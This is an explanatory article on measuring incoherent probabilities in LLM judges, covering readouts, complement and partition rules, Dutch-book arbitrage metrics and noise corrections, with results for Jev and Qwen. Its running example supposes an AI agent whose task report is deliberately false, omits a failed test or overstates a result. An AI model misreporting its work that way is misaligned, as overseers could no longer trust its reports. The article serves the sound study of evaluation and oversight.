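# Incoherent probabilities in the judgments of language model evaluators

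## What does it mean for a judge's probabilities to be coherent?

An LLM judge, or evaluator, is a large language model used to assess text. It receives an answer, a report or a log of what an AI system did, along with instructions in ordinary language, and returns a verdict or a probability, such as 0.8 that the answer is correct or 0.3 that the system broke a rule. Judges often face several questions about the same text, and when those questions are logically related, probability theory limits which combinations of answers make sense. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Otherwise it is incoherent, as language models' answers often are.

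Judges became common because the alternatives are slow or crude. Human raters apply subtle criteria well, but there are never enough of them. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, which helps little when a question has no single right answer. Judges are also an expense. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 at about $12 per thousand judgments, and each new model tested requires new judgments. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) links reliable evaluation to comparing AI systems, deploying them, and giving them feedback during later training.

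### What happens to the numbers

Software usually acts on a judge's probability through a threshold. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) use two in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*. Their judge reads the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a task and estimates the probability that the agent completed it. Records below the lower threshold automatically count as failures and those above the upper one as successes, and a person reads the rest. Assuming each record takes six minutes to read, they estimate that the judge they trained would save reviewers about 59 hours per thousand web tasks. Li, Miao and colleagues accept a cheap judge's verdict if its probability is high enough, and otherwise let a stronger, more expensive model decide.

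Judgments also become rewards in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A rubric lists criteria with weights, the judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and third criteria gets a reward of 4/6, or about 0.67. The training algorithm then makes answers with high rewards more likely. Formally, each mark is a random draw from the judge's distribution over true and false, so the judge's probability for "true" still determines how often an answer gets credit for a criterion.

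Much of the recent evidence on coherence comes from typed-decision models, which answer a declared yes/no or multiple-choice question with probabilities instead of text. One is Jev, a commercial service that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026.

### Three ways to read a probability off a model

Researchers have to choose a method for extracting a language model's probability for a claim, because the model has no single internal number that serves as one. This method is called the readout.

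The first readout uses next-token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so Gan and colleagues make theirs answer with one word, SUCCESS or FAIL, and compute P(SUCCESS) / (P(SUCCESS) + P(FAIL)). If the two words get 0.60 and 0.20, the readout is 0.75, ignoring the 0.20 that went to other tokens. This method takes little compute and gives fine-grained values, but it is sensitive to how the model splits words into tokens, as *CLSGen* (2026) notes in a review of these methods. It also works badly for a judge that writes out its reasoning first, because that reasoning has already settled the verdict by the time the judge states it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the token probabilities at that point cannot show which other verdicts were in contention.

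The second readout is a number the model writes out. Written probabilities tend to be overconfident, and they are coarse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B for 960 written probabilities and got eight distinct values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of the answers.

The third is repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times and taking the share of samples that agree. Each sample requires a separate run. The method also assumes that the variation between samples matches the model's uncertainty about the world, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) spell out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

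The choice of readout can affect how well a judge's scores separate successes from failures. Gan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge on web tasks with two readouts. When the score was a written probability, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 90% of the time. When the score was the vote share over ten samples, this happened about 69% of the time. If a set of answers is incoherent, the model's beliefs may therefore not fit together, or the readout may not reflect them. Matta and colleagues distinguish these two explanations.

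### Four answers about one report

Suppose an AI agent finishes a job and writes a report on it. A judge reads the report and answers four questions, each in a separate request.

| Claim about the report | Judge's probability |
|---|---|
| It contains no false statement | 0.55 |
| It is false by mistake | 0.30 |
| It is deliberately false | 0.25 |
| It contains a false statement | 0.45 |

A report could contain both an honest mistake and a lie, so "deliberately false" here means that at least one of the report's falsehoods is deliberate, and "false by mistake" means that it contains falsehoods and all of them are mistakes. With these definitions, exactly one of the first three claims is true of any report.

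The probabilities of the first three claims should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.10. The second and third claims cover every way a report can contain a false statement, so their probabilities should sum to that of the fourth claim, 0.45, but 0.30 + 0.25 is 0.55. The first and fourth claims are negations of each other, and their probabilities sum to exactly 1, so checking only that pair would not reveal the incoherence.

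The gap is large enough to change a decision. If a human reviews every report whose probability of containing a false statement is at least 0.5, this report would skip review based on the direct answer of 0.45, but would be reviewed based on the probabilities of the two subcategories, which add up to 0.55.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives a general definition that covers such cases. It starts with a list of every way the world could be and, for each, which claims would be true. Here there are three possibilities. In the order of the table, an accurate report gives (1, 0, 0, 0), a mistaken one (0, 1, 0, 1) and a deceptive one (0, 0, 1, 1). A set of answers is coherent if it is a weighted average of these rows, where the weights are the probabilities of the three possibilities and so are nonnegative and sum to 1. No such weights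 yield the judge's answers, (0.55, 0.30, 0.25, 0.45). More than one change would make them coherent. As they stand, a bettor who could trade at these numbers would be certain of a profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) apply this betting test in *Dutch Books for Language Models*.

### The rules

The simplest relation is the complement rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a test suite for typed-decision models, illustrates a small violation with a customer's message. A model gives 0.80 to "the customer asks for a refund" and 0.25 to "the customer does not", so the sum exceeds 1 by 0.05.

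A partition is a set of categories of which exactly one must apply, so its probabilities must sum to 1. The probability of a broad category must therefore equal the sum of its subcategories' probabilities. The judge of the agent's report violated both rules.

If one category lies wholly inside another, the inner one cannot be more probable. This rule is weaker than the rules for sums because an inequality can miss errors that an equation would expose. "Deliberately false" (0.25) and the mistaken reports (0.30) both lie inside "contains a false statement" (0.45), and both have lower probabilities, so the four answers pass every nesting check even though they fail the sums.

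Overlapping categories can apply together without either containing the other. Let A be "the report leaves out a failed test", with P(A) = 0.7, and B be "the report overstates a result", with P(B) = 0.6. The probability of both cannot exceed the smaller of the two, 0.6. It also has a floor. A and B between them take up 1.3 of probability and only 1 is available, so at least 0.3 must belong to cases where both hold. In general, by what mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds,

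max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

Any answer between 0.3 and 0.6 for the probability that both hold is coherent here, so the check is loose. It becomes stricter if the judge also gives the probability that at least one holds, because P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). If the judge answers 0.9 for "at least one", its answer for "both" must be 0.4 to be coherent.

Conditional probabilities pin things down further. Write P(A | B) for the probability of A given that B is true. The product rule is

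P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B).

If the judge gives 0.8 to "leaves out a failed test, given that it overstates a result", then the probability of both must be 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The law of total probability adds up the two routes to A:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B).

If P(A) is 0.7, P(A and not B) must be 0.22, so P(A | not B) must be 0.22 / 0.4 = 0.55. If a judge gave 0.9 for P(A | not B) instead, its answers would imply P(A) = 0.84, which contradicts the 0.7 it stated directly. Matta and colleagues apply the product rule to questions that take two steps to answer. The confidence in the whole answer should equal the confidence in the first step times the confidence in the second, given the first.

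Checking whether a judge's probabilities are coherent requires questions about the same events, given the same evidence. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) therefore specifies the event, the evidence and the expected relation between the answers before comparing them. This matters most for multiple-choice questions, where a model spreads its probability over the listed options even if none of them is correct. A yes/no question about one option doesn't assume that the correct answer is on the list, so the model can give that option a different probability without contradicting itself.

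### Coherence against accuracy and calibration

A judge's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, which can be tested without knowing the truth. Accuracy is how close the probabilities come to the truth. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. An answer of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Chen and Li sum the squared differences over all the categories of a question. This doubles the score for a yes/no question, so scores from different studies are comparable only if they use the same formula.

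A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies across many cases, so that about 70% of the claims it gives 0.7 turn out to be true. A judge can easily achieve this without knowing anything about individual cases. Matta and colleagues give the example of a constant predictor. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a judge that assigns 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, though it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one (its Brier score is 0.21). It is also incoherent, because it would give two incompatible answers to the same question 0.7 each, and these probabilities sum to more than 1.

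Kato shows that a predictor can be calibrated and still give incoherent probabilities in every case. In the example, a claim is true half the time, and the predictor always gives the claim a correct 0 or 1 but gives its negation 0.5. Both sets of answers are calibrated, since the negation is also true half the time, yet each pair sums to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1. The sums still average 1, and Kato proves that this holds for all calibrated answers. An average that stays away from 1 is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but scattered violations in individual cases may not be.

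Coherence without accuracy is just as easy to produce. A forecaster who gives 0.99 to "no false statement" and 0.01 to "contains a false statement" is coherent, but if the report contains a lie, the forecast is badly wrong, with a Brier score of 0.98. A judge with no information can also pass the tests. Li, He and Li observe that on a three-way partition, answering 1/3 to every single category and 2/3 to every complement satisfies all the identities they check. Feng's control was a similar dummy that ignored its input and spread probability evenly over the options. It scored 89.4 out of 100 for coherence at chance accuracy, while the 21 real typed-decision models in the same test scored between 56.5 and 83.9 for coherence.

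Decisions depend on which side of a threshold a probability falls on. Chen and Li built small artificial populations in which they could calculate the correct probability of an event. For one event it was 0.694. Jev gave 0.84 when they asked a yes/no question and 0.97 when they offered the same event as one of two options. They set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and the penalty for declining to answer at 0.10, so answering is better than declining only when the answer has a probability above 0.9 of being right. Jev's 0.84 therefore leads to declining, while its 0.97 leads to answering yes, which has an expected penalty of 0.306 given the correct probability. If Jev had given 0.97 both times, its probabilities would have agreed, but both would have led to the worse decision.

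## How is incoherence measured?

The simplest measure of incoherence is the residual, which is the probability a judge states for a claim minus the probability its other answers imply for that claim. The judge of the agent's report gave 0.45 to "contains a false statement", but its answers for the two subcategories imply 0.55, so the residual is −0.10, or 0.10 in size. For a claim and its negation, the residual is P(A) + P(not A) − 1. For nested categories, the residual is max(0, inner − outer), because the judge is incoherent only if it gives the inner category a higher probability than the outer one. If a judge gives 0.66 to the inner category and 0.60 to the outer, the residual is 0.06.

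Li and colleagues report two averages for their negation tests, because residuals of +0.10 and −0.10 average to zero. The average size of the residuals shows how far the answers typically are from coherent, and the signed average shows whether they lean toward yes or no. The researchers also count the pairs in which both answers fall on the same side of 0.5, because software with a threshold at 0.5 would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both.

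Some checks compare whole distributions. Feng gives the example of a multiple-choice question about which team should handle a customer's request, asked twice with the options in a different order. The first answer gives probabilities of 0.70 for billing, 0.20 for engineering and 0.10 for retention, and the second gives 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. The total variation between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0.08 + 0.04 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.08. The sum is halved because probability moved from one option to another would otherwise count twice. Total variation also equals the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any group of options.

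*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tests two typed-decision models, Jev and Laya, by adding up the probabilities each model gives to subcategories and comparing the totals with its answers to a question that offers only the broad categories. The difference, measured as total variation, is a lower bound on the disagreement about the subcategories themselves. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "false by mistake" and 0.15 to "deliberately false" in one format, and the reverse in another. The model gives "contains a false statement" 0.45 in both formats, so the difference between broad categories is zero, although the total variation between the full distributions is 0.15.

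Benchmarks often convert such gaps into passes and failures. Feng counts a test as passed if the violation is at most 0.05 and scores a model by its share of passes, so violations of 0.06 and 0.60 lower the score equally (a graded version of the score does distinguish them). The same tolerance applies to rules whose largest possible violations differ. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1 and can miss that by at most 1, while P(A and B) + P(A or B) can differ from P(A) + P(B) by up to 2.

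### Betting against the judge

A residual tests one rule at a time, and a judge's answers might break a rule that nobody thought to check. Betting provides a test that covers all the rules at once. The test treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, and lets a bettor buy or sell whole or fractional tickets at these prices. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes money in every possible outcome. Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem states that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews (2026) emphasizes in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem holds in both directions, so if no Dutch book exists, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

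If all the prices come from a single probability distribution, each ticket's price equals its expected payout under that distribution. Every combination of bets then has an expected profit of zero, so none can make a profit in every outcome.

For the other direction, each set of answers corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per claim. The coherent sets form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are the possible outcomes. If a judge's answers lie outside the solid, a flat surface separates them from it, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

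Andrews and Sarkar, in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this yes-or-no test into a number, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee. They used it on language models' forecasts of stock returns, but the method works for any claims whose logical relations are clear. The events E₁, …, Eₙ are the claims, and p₁, …, pₙ are the stated probabilities. The atoms are the possibilities in Kato's definition, and an incidence matrix M gives each one a column, with Mᵢⱼ = 1 if claim i is true in atom j and 0 otherwise. For the agent's report it looks like this:

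| Claim about the report | Price | Accurate | Mistaken | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains no false statement | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It is false by mistake | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It is deliberately false | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It contains a false statement | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each claim, positive to buy and negative to sell. If atom j turns out to be the real one, a bet on claim i earns bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The arbitrage profit is the solution of a linear program, an optimization problem in which all the formulas are linear:

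maximize over b: the smallest value, across atoms j, of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The cap on total stakes is necessary because a bettor with a Dutch book could otherwise increase the profit without limit by scaling up every bet.

The bettor can sell this judge a third of a ticket on each of "no false statement", "false by mistake" and "deliberately false". The sales bring in (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.367. Exactly one of the three claims is true, so the bettor always pays out 1/3 and keeps 0.10/3, or about 0.033. The bettor can earn the same amount with a different Dutch book, by buying a third of a ticket on "contains a false statement" and selling a third of a ticket on each of its two subcategories. The payouts cancel whichever of the three claims is true, which leaves a profit of (0.30 + 0.25 − 0.45) / 3.

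To confirm that no combination does better, one can solve the dual, a second linear program with the same answer:

minimize over π: the largest value, across claims i, of |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ|.

Here π is a probability distribution over the atoms. The dual minimizes the largest change to any one stated probability needed to make the answers coherent. For the report, the resulting answers are about 0.517, 0.267, 0.217 and 0.483, in the order of the table, and each differs from the judge's answer by about 0.033. No coherent set is closer, because the probabilities of the three exclusive claims sum to 1.10, so at least one must fall by at least a third of the 0.10 excess. So 0.033 is both the guaranteed profit per unit staked and the largest single adjustment needed to reach coherence.

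An arbitrage profit can differ from the corresponding residual. A gap of 0.10 between a claim and its negation would yield a profit of 0.05, since the bettor splits the stake between two tickets instead of three. Computers solve linear programs quickly for their size, but the program can become large because the number of atoms can grow very quickly. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's return into four bins, which makes 4⁴ = 256 atoms over four days, and 20 unrelated yes/no claims would make more than a million.

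### Giving more weight to gaps near 0 and 1

Suppose one forecaster gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, while another gives 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum is 0.10 away from 1, and each pair allows an arbitrage profit of 0.05. But the second forecaster's 0.89 implies 0.11 for the negation, which is eleven times the stated 0.01. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) consider it counterintuitive to rate the two cases as equally bad. They propose two measures that rate them differently, both designed for language models that forecast real events.

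Their logarithmic arbitrage metric also measures a guaranteed profit, but the price changes as the bettor trades. Moving the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the claim is true and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it is false, with natural logarithms. The metric V is the largest total that the bettor can guarantee across all the related claims. For a claim x with stated probability F(x), and its negation ¬x, it is

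V = −2 log( √(F(x)(1 − F(¬x))) + √((1 − F(x))F(¬x)) ).

If the claim is priced at 0.5 and its negation at 0.6, the two square roots are √0.20 and √0.30. They add up to about 0.995, so V is about 0.010. The bettor makes this much by moving the claim's price from 0.5 to 0.449 and the negation's from 0.6 to 0.551. If the claim is true, the bettor loses 0.106 on the claim and gains 0.117 on the negation. If it is false, the bettor gains 0.096 on the claim and loses 0.086 on the negation. The profit is about 0.010 either way. For prices of 0.89 and 0.01, V is 0.057.

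Paleka and colleagues fail a forecaster on any check where V reaches 0.01. They chose this cutoff to match a forecaster who gives the Republican and Democratic parties a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election. Because they measure every violation as a profit in the same currency, they can add up violations of different rules. The method also extends to conditional probabilities, because a bet on A given B is cancelled, with no gain or loss, if B is false.

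The frequentist metric starts from a forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports how often an event occurred. Such a forecaster would be slightly incoherent by chance if it ran new simulations for each question. Its error has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks toward 0 and 1. With 400 simulations this is 0.025 at p = 0.5 but only 0.005 at p = 0.01, so chance is a much worse explanation for a large gap at the extremes. For a claim with stated probability p and a negation with q, the metric is

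|p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. An appendix to the 2024 version of *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* sets the cutoff at 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations (a 99% test) for a forecaster with 400 simulations. The 400 is a choice about strictness. Nobody estimated it from the noise of an actual model, so a violation on this test does not prove that a particular model's answers differ by more than its own noise.

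Log-odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), are a third way to stretch the ends of the scale. On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave frontier language models short sets of records and tested their answers against the law of total probability. For each question, the residual is the logit of the direct answer minus the logit of the value that the model's other answers imply. The agent's report has a direct answer of 0.45 and an implied value of 0.55, so its log-odds residual is −0.40. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

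The formulas give the following values for the two forecasters:

| Measure | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the sum from 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrage profit with total stakes of 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic arbitrage metric | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Frequentist metric | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds residual, in size | 0.41 | 2.50 |

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) offers a framework that makes these choices look less arbitrary. It defines incoherence as the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, so the definition of distance determines the weighting. Squared distance again rates the two forecasters equally. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the expected extra penalty under logarithmic scoring, gives more weight to incoherence in probabilities near 0 and 1. For a claim and its negation,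 it equals the logarithmic arbitrage metric.

The best weighting for a judge depends on how its answers are used. If software acts only when a probability exceeds 0.5, it makes no difference whether the judge gives a violation a probability of 0.01 or 0.11. If a person reviews every case with at least a 5% chance of serious harm, a probability of 0.11 leads to a review and 0.01 does not.

### Separating incoherence from noise

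Many models return slightly different answers to identical requests, and this repeat noise alone can push a sum away from 1. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice to estimate a noise floor, the average violation that a coherent model with the same noise would show. If s₁ and s₂ are the two answers about a statement, and n₁ and n₂ the two answers about its negation, each pair contributes

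|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2.

Subtracting one round's violation from the other's removes the model's consistent errors and leaves only noise. The difference contains the noise of two rounds, which makes it √2 times as large as the noise of one, so it is divided by √2. Suppose the answers are 0.70 and 0.36 in the first round and 0.68 and 0.35 in the second. The violations are 0.06 and 0.03, which differ by 0.03, so the pair contributes 0.03/√2, or about 0.021, to the floor. The correction is exact if the noise is independent and normally distributed, and approximate for answers with two decimals like Jev's. Jev's floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its average violation.

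Andrews and Sarkar asked their main model each question five times, computed the arbitrage profit for each round and averaged the five profits. This measures the average incoherence of a single round. Averaging the answers before computing the profit would have measured the incoherence of the average answers instead, and would have given the same or a lower number because opposite errors cancel.

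Noise can also come from the wording. A model may give consistent answers to a fixed prompt but different ones when "What is the probability that" becomes "How likely is it that". Potash asked some questions in three wordings and separated the residuals into rewording noise and persistent incoherence:

noise² = the average, over questions, of the variance across the three wordings

persistent² = the average, over questions, of (mean residual)² − noise²/3

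The subtraction is needed because averaging over three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

Suppose one question has residuals of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the three wordings, and another has 0.2, 0 and −0.2. Each has a variance of 0.04, so the rewording noise is 0.2. The mean residuals are 0.3 and 0, and their squares average 0.045. Subtracting 0.04/3 leaves about 0.032, and the square root gives a persistent incoherence of 0.18. All of it comes from the first question, whose residuals are positive in every wording.

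The correction can change a comparison between models. In Potash's test, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average residual, 0.26, but their persistent incoherence was 0.11 and 0.28. These estimates are rough because each rests on 83 sets of related questions, and the 95% interval for Gemini runs from 0.10 to 0.40. Without rewording the questions, it is hard to tell how much of a violation comes from the logic of a question rather than from its wording. Li and colleagues had no paraphrase test, but they described the same event in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its average negation violation of 0.064.

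Assigning different roles in the prompts creates a related problem. It is unclear whether a model's probabilities when it plays a weather forecaster should agree with its probabilities in another role, so Andrews recommends using one role for a whole batch of questions.

### Other ways to get a misleading number

Saturation, the clustering of answers near 0 and 1, makes a model look coherent on the ordinary probability scale. If a model gives 0.99 to a claim and 0.02 to its negation, the sum is only 0.01 too high. To compare Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on pairs where the two systems' probabilities for the statement itself were within 0.10 of each other. Potash kept only questions whose correct answers lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Even on these questions, between 6.6% and 9.6% of each model's answers were at most 0.01 or at least 0.99.

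Log-odds spread out differences between probabilities near 0 and 1, but they are infinite at 0 and 1 themselves. Researchers handle this by clipping, which replaces any probability beyond a chosen bound with the bound itself. The choice of bounds can affect the result. Qwen's average violation on the log-odds scale exceeded Jev's by 1.74 with the original bounds of 0.01 and 0.99, and by 1.24 with bounds of 0.05 and 0.95. Qwen's next-token readout had produced 18.1% of its answers at the original bounds, compared with 0.5% for Jev.

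Rounding alone creates small violations. If a model returns two decimals, three equally likely categories each get 0.33, and the sum is 0.99. Rounding coherent answers to two decimals moves each by at most 0.005, so by the dual it cannot create an arbitrage profit above 0.005. With the four decimals that Andrews and Sarkar requested, the limit is 0.00005. Rounding can affect sums more because the errors can accumulate. Joy allows half a unit in the last decimal place per option, or 0.75 for a question with 150 options and two decimals. In practice, no sum of Jev's probabilities over one question's options was off by more than 0.01, and Joy rescaled the answers to sum to 1 before comparing them.

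Other apparent violations come from how a question is worded. One category in Li and colleagues' data is "contradiction", meaning that a text rules a claim out. "Not contradiction" is in effect a double negative, and a model that misreads it may still have consistent views about the text. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison without such categories. They also asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" instead of "Is the label not X?", which English speakers can take as a leading question.

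Coherent probabilities can look incoherent when a question leaves out a definition. Each of Li and colleagues' questions states that exactly one category applies. Suppose the questions about the agent's report had left this out, and the judge took "false by mistake" and "deliberately false" to mean that the report contains at least one falsehood of that kind. A report could then be both. If the judge thinks there is a 0.10 chance of both, its probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 imply 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.45 for "contains a false statement", which matches its direct answer. Its answer of 0.55 for "no false statement" fits as well. In the linear program, this reading adds a fourth atom in which both kinds of falsehood occur, and the arbitrage profit for the same probabilities drops from 0.033 to zero.

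The value also depends on which claims the researcher includes. With the original definitions, the complement pair in the agent's report has an arbitrage profit of zero, and adding the two subcategories raises it to 0.033. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events can raise this profit but never lower it, so a judge can look less coherent on a longer list of questions without changing any answer. An average of residuals can rise or fall when claims are added. The two sums have residuals of 0.10 each, and including the complement pair, which has a residual of 0, lowers the average from 0.10 to 0.067.

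## Do judges agree with themselves about a statement, its negation and its alternatives?

Language models rarely give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to exactly 1. Li and colleagues compared Jev with two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B and found that how far the sum is from 1 depends heavily on the readout. Both systems were classifying text in this test, not judging an AI's behaviour.

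The test items came from two public datasets. In the 100 from ChaosNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In the 60 from PubMedQA, it reads a medical research question with passages from a study, and decides whether the passages support the answer yes (affirmative) or no (negative), or leave the question open (inconclusive). The first task resembles fact-checking, where a judge decides whether a source supports a claim.

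Li and colleagues asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three possible labels X, they asked whether the item's label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. For the tenth question, they listed all three labels and asked which one applies. They sent each question in a separate request and stated each time that exactly one label applies, so all ten answers should fit a single distribution over the three labels.

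### A statement and its negation

Three labels on 160 items make 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

| | Jev | Qwen, next-token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs that miss by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's next-token readout mostly failed by giving too little probability to both a statement and its negation. On average it gave 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment", which sum to 0.53 instead of 1. It rejected both in 196 of the 480 pairs.

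The same model's written probabilities leaned the other way, toward accepting both statements in a pair. Their sums were off from 1 by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but those errors were larger. This is consistent with how coarse the written probabilities are. If nearly every answer is 0.95 or 0.05, a pair sums to exactly 1 when one answer is high and the other is low, to 1.9 when both are high, and to 0.1 when both are low.

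Jev's lead over the next-token readout held under the controls. Averaging Jev's two rounds of answers, which removes some of the repeat noise, lowered its gap only from 0.064 to 0.063. On the 253 pairs where the two systems gave the statement similar probabilities, Jev's gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so extreme answers don't explain the lead. Li and colleagues also dropped the labels "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives. The difference then grew, to 0.057 for Jev against 0.385 for Qwen, because Qwen had been most coherent on those labels. Jev's lead over the written probabilities is much smaller, at 0.058.

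Jev was least coherent when it was least certain. When it gave the statement a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, its probabilities for the statement and its negation summed to a number that differed from 1 by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.018 when the statement's probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for error, but the gap was also smaller for these confident answers on the log-odds scale, at 0.24 compared with 0.64 for uncertain ones. The gap in Qwen's next-token probabilities was nearly as large for confident answers (0.272) as for uncertain ones (0.296).

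These results all come from one open-weight language model, Qwen, with its reasoning mode off. They may not hold for stronger models, since OpenAI's GPT-5 satisfied the complement rule almost perfectly in a separate comparison with people.

### Three alternatives, asked about one at a time

When Li and colleagues added up Jev's answers to the three questions of the form "is the label X?", the total averaged 1.14, and it exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's next-token probabilities averaged 0.71.

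Jev's sums are too high because it leans toward "yes". Exactly one of three labels applies, so coherent answers to the three questions must average 1/3. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. A negation pair includes this excess once. Jev also overrated negated statements by 0.007, so its pairs exceeded 1 by an average of 0.054. A three-way sum includes the excess three times, so these sums exceeded 1 by an average of 0.141. The same lean toward "yes" can therefore make a system look fairly good on negations and noticeably worse on a full set of alternatives.

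| Rule (average violation) | Jev | Qwen, next-token |
|---|---|---|
| The three labels sum to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Either Y or Z" equals Y plus Z | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| X and "either Y or Z" sum to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The yes/no answer matches the multiple-choice answer | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| X is no more probable than a category that contains it | 0.013 | 0.033 |

Jev underrated explicit alternatives, giving "either Y or Z" an average of 0.137 less than the total it gave Y and Z separately. The judges followed the nesting rule most closely. Jev broke it by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen did so in 14.5%.

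The mismatch between formats matters to anyone who combines them, because rescaling does not remove it. Jev's multiple-choice probabilities always sum to 1. Its yes/no probabilities still differed from them by 0.096 after being rescaled to sum to 1 as well. Rescaling multiplies all the yes/no probabilities by the same factor, so it cannot correct differences in how probable the labels are relative to one another.

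Chen and Li measured how such a mismatch affects decisions. In their 1,000 small artificial populations, Jev's answers to a yes/no question and a two-option question about the same event differed by 0.194 on average. With the penalty for declining again at 0.10, switching formats changed the action in 32.8% of cases, always from answering to declining or the reverse.

There is little evidence on actual judging. Li and colleagues cite *JEV-as-a-Judge* for a check on 48 judging examples, where Jev's complement gap was 0.045 and its gap between formats was 0.055. Both are somewhat smaller than in the classification test, but 48 examples are too few to show whether judging is easier.

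### Readouts that are nearly always certain

Matta and colleagues studied models' confidence in their own answers, mainly using a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and measured the model's confidence in each answer with all three readouts. For the token-based readout, the model saw the question with a proposed answer and replied True or False.

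Different answers to one factual question exclude each other, so their confidences should not sum to more than 1. The sums of the written confidences differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, and those of the token-based confidences by 4.132. Sums this large arise when a model produces many answers and is nearly certain of each; six answers at 0.99 add up to 5.94. Matta and colleagues note that written sums can also grow if a model mixes fractions with percentages, but token-based confidences don't have this problem and their sums are nearly as far from 1. The sampling-based confidences are shares of a whole, so they always sum to exactly 1, whether or not the model is coherent.

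The ranking changed when they applied the product rule to two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" Written confidence missed by 0.060, the token-based readout by 0.268, and sampling by 0.257.

Written confidence did well here because it hardly varied. If a model gives 0.99 to the whole question and to each of its two steps, the product is 0.98 and the gap is only 0.01, regardless of whether its answers about films are correct. Giving uniformly high confidence almost guarantees a small gap on the product rule, but it also makes the probabilities of rival answers add up to well over 1.

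Matta and colleagues also compared the whole question with its second step alone. Once the model has the director's name, it only needs to find the birthplace, so its confidence should not fall. With sampling, its confidence fell on 31.0% of the questions. For saturated confidence, they report a rate of 4.9%, which they attribute to a ceiling. If confidence in the whole question and in the second step are both near 1, neither can exceed the other by much.

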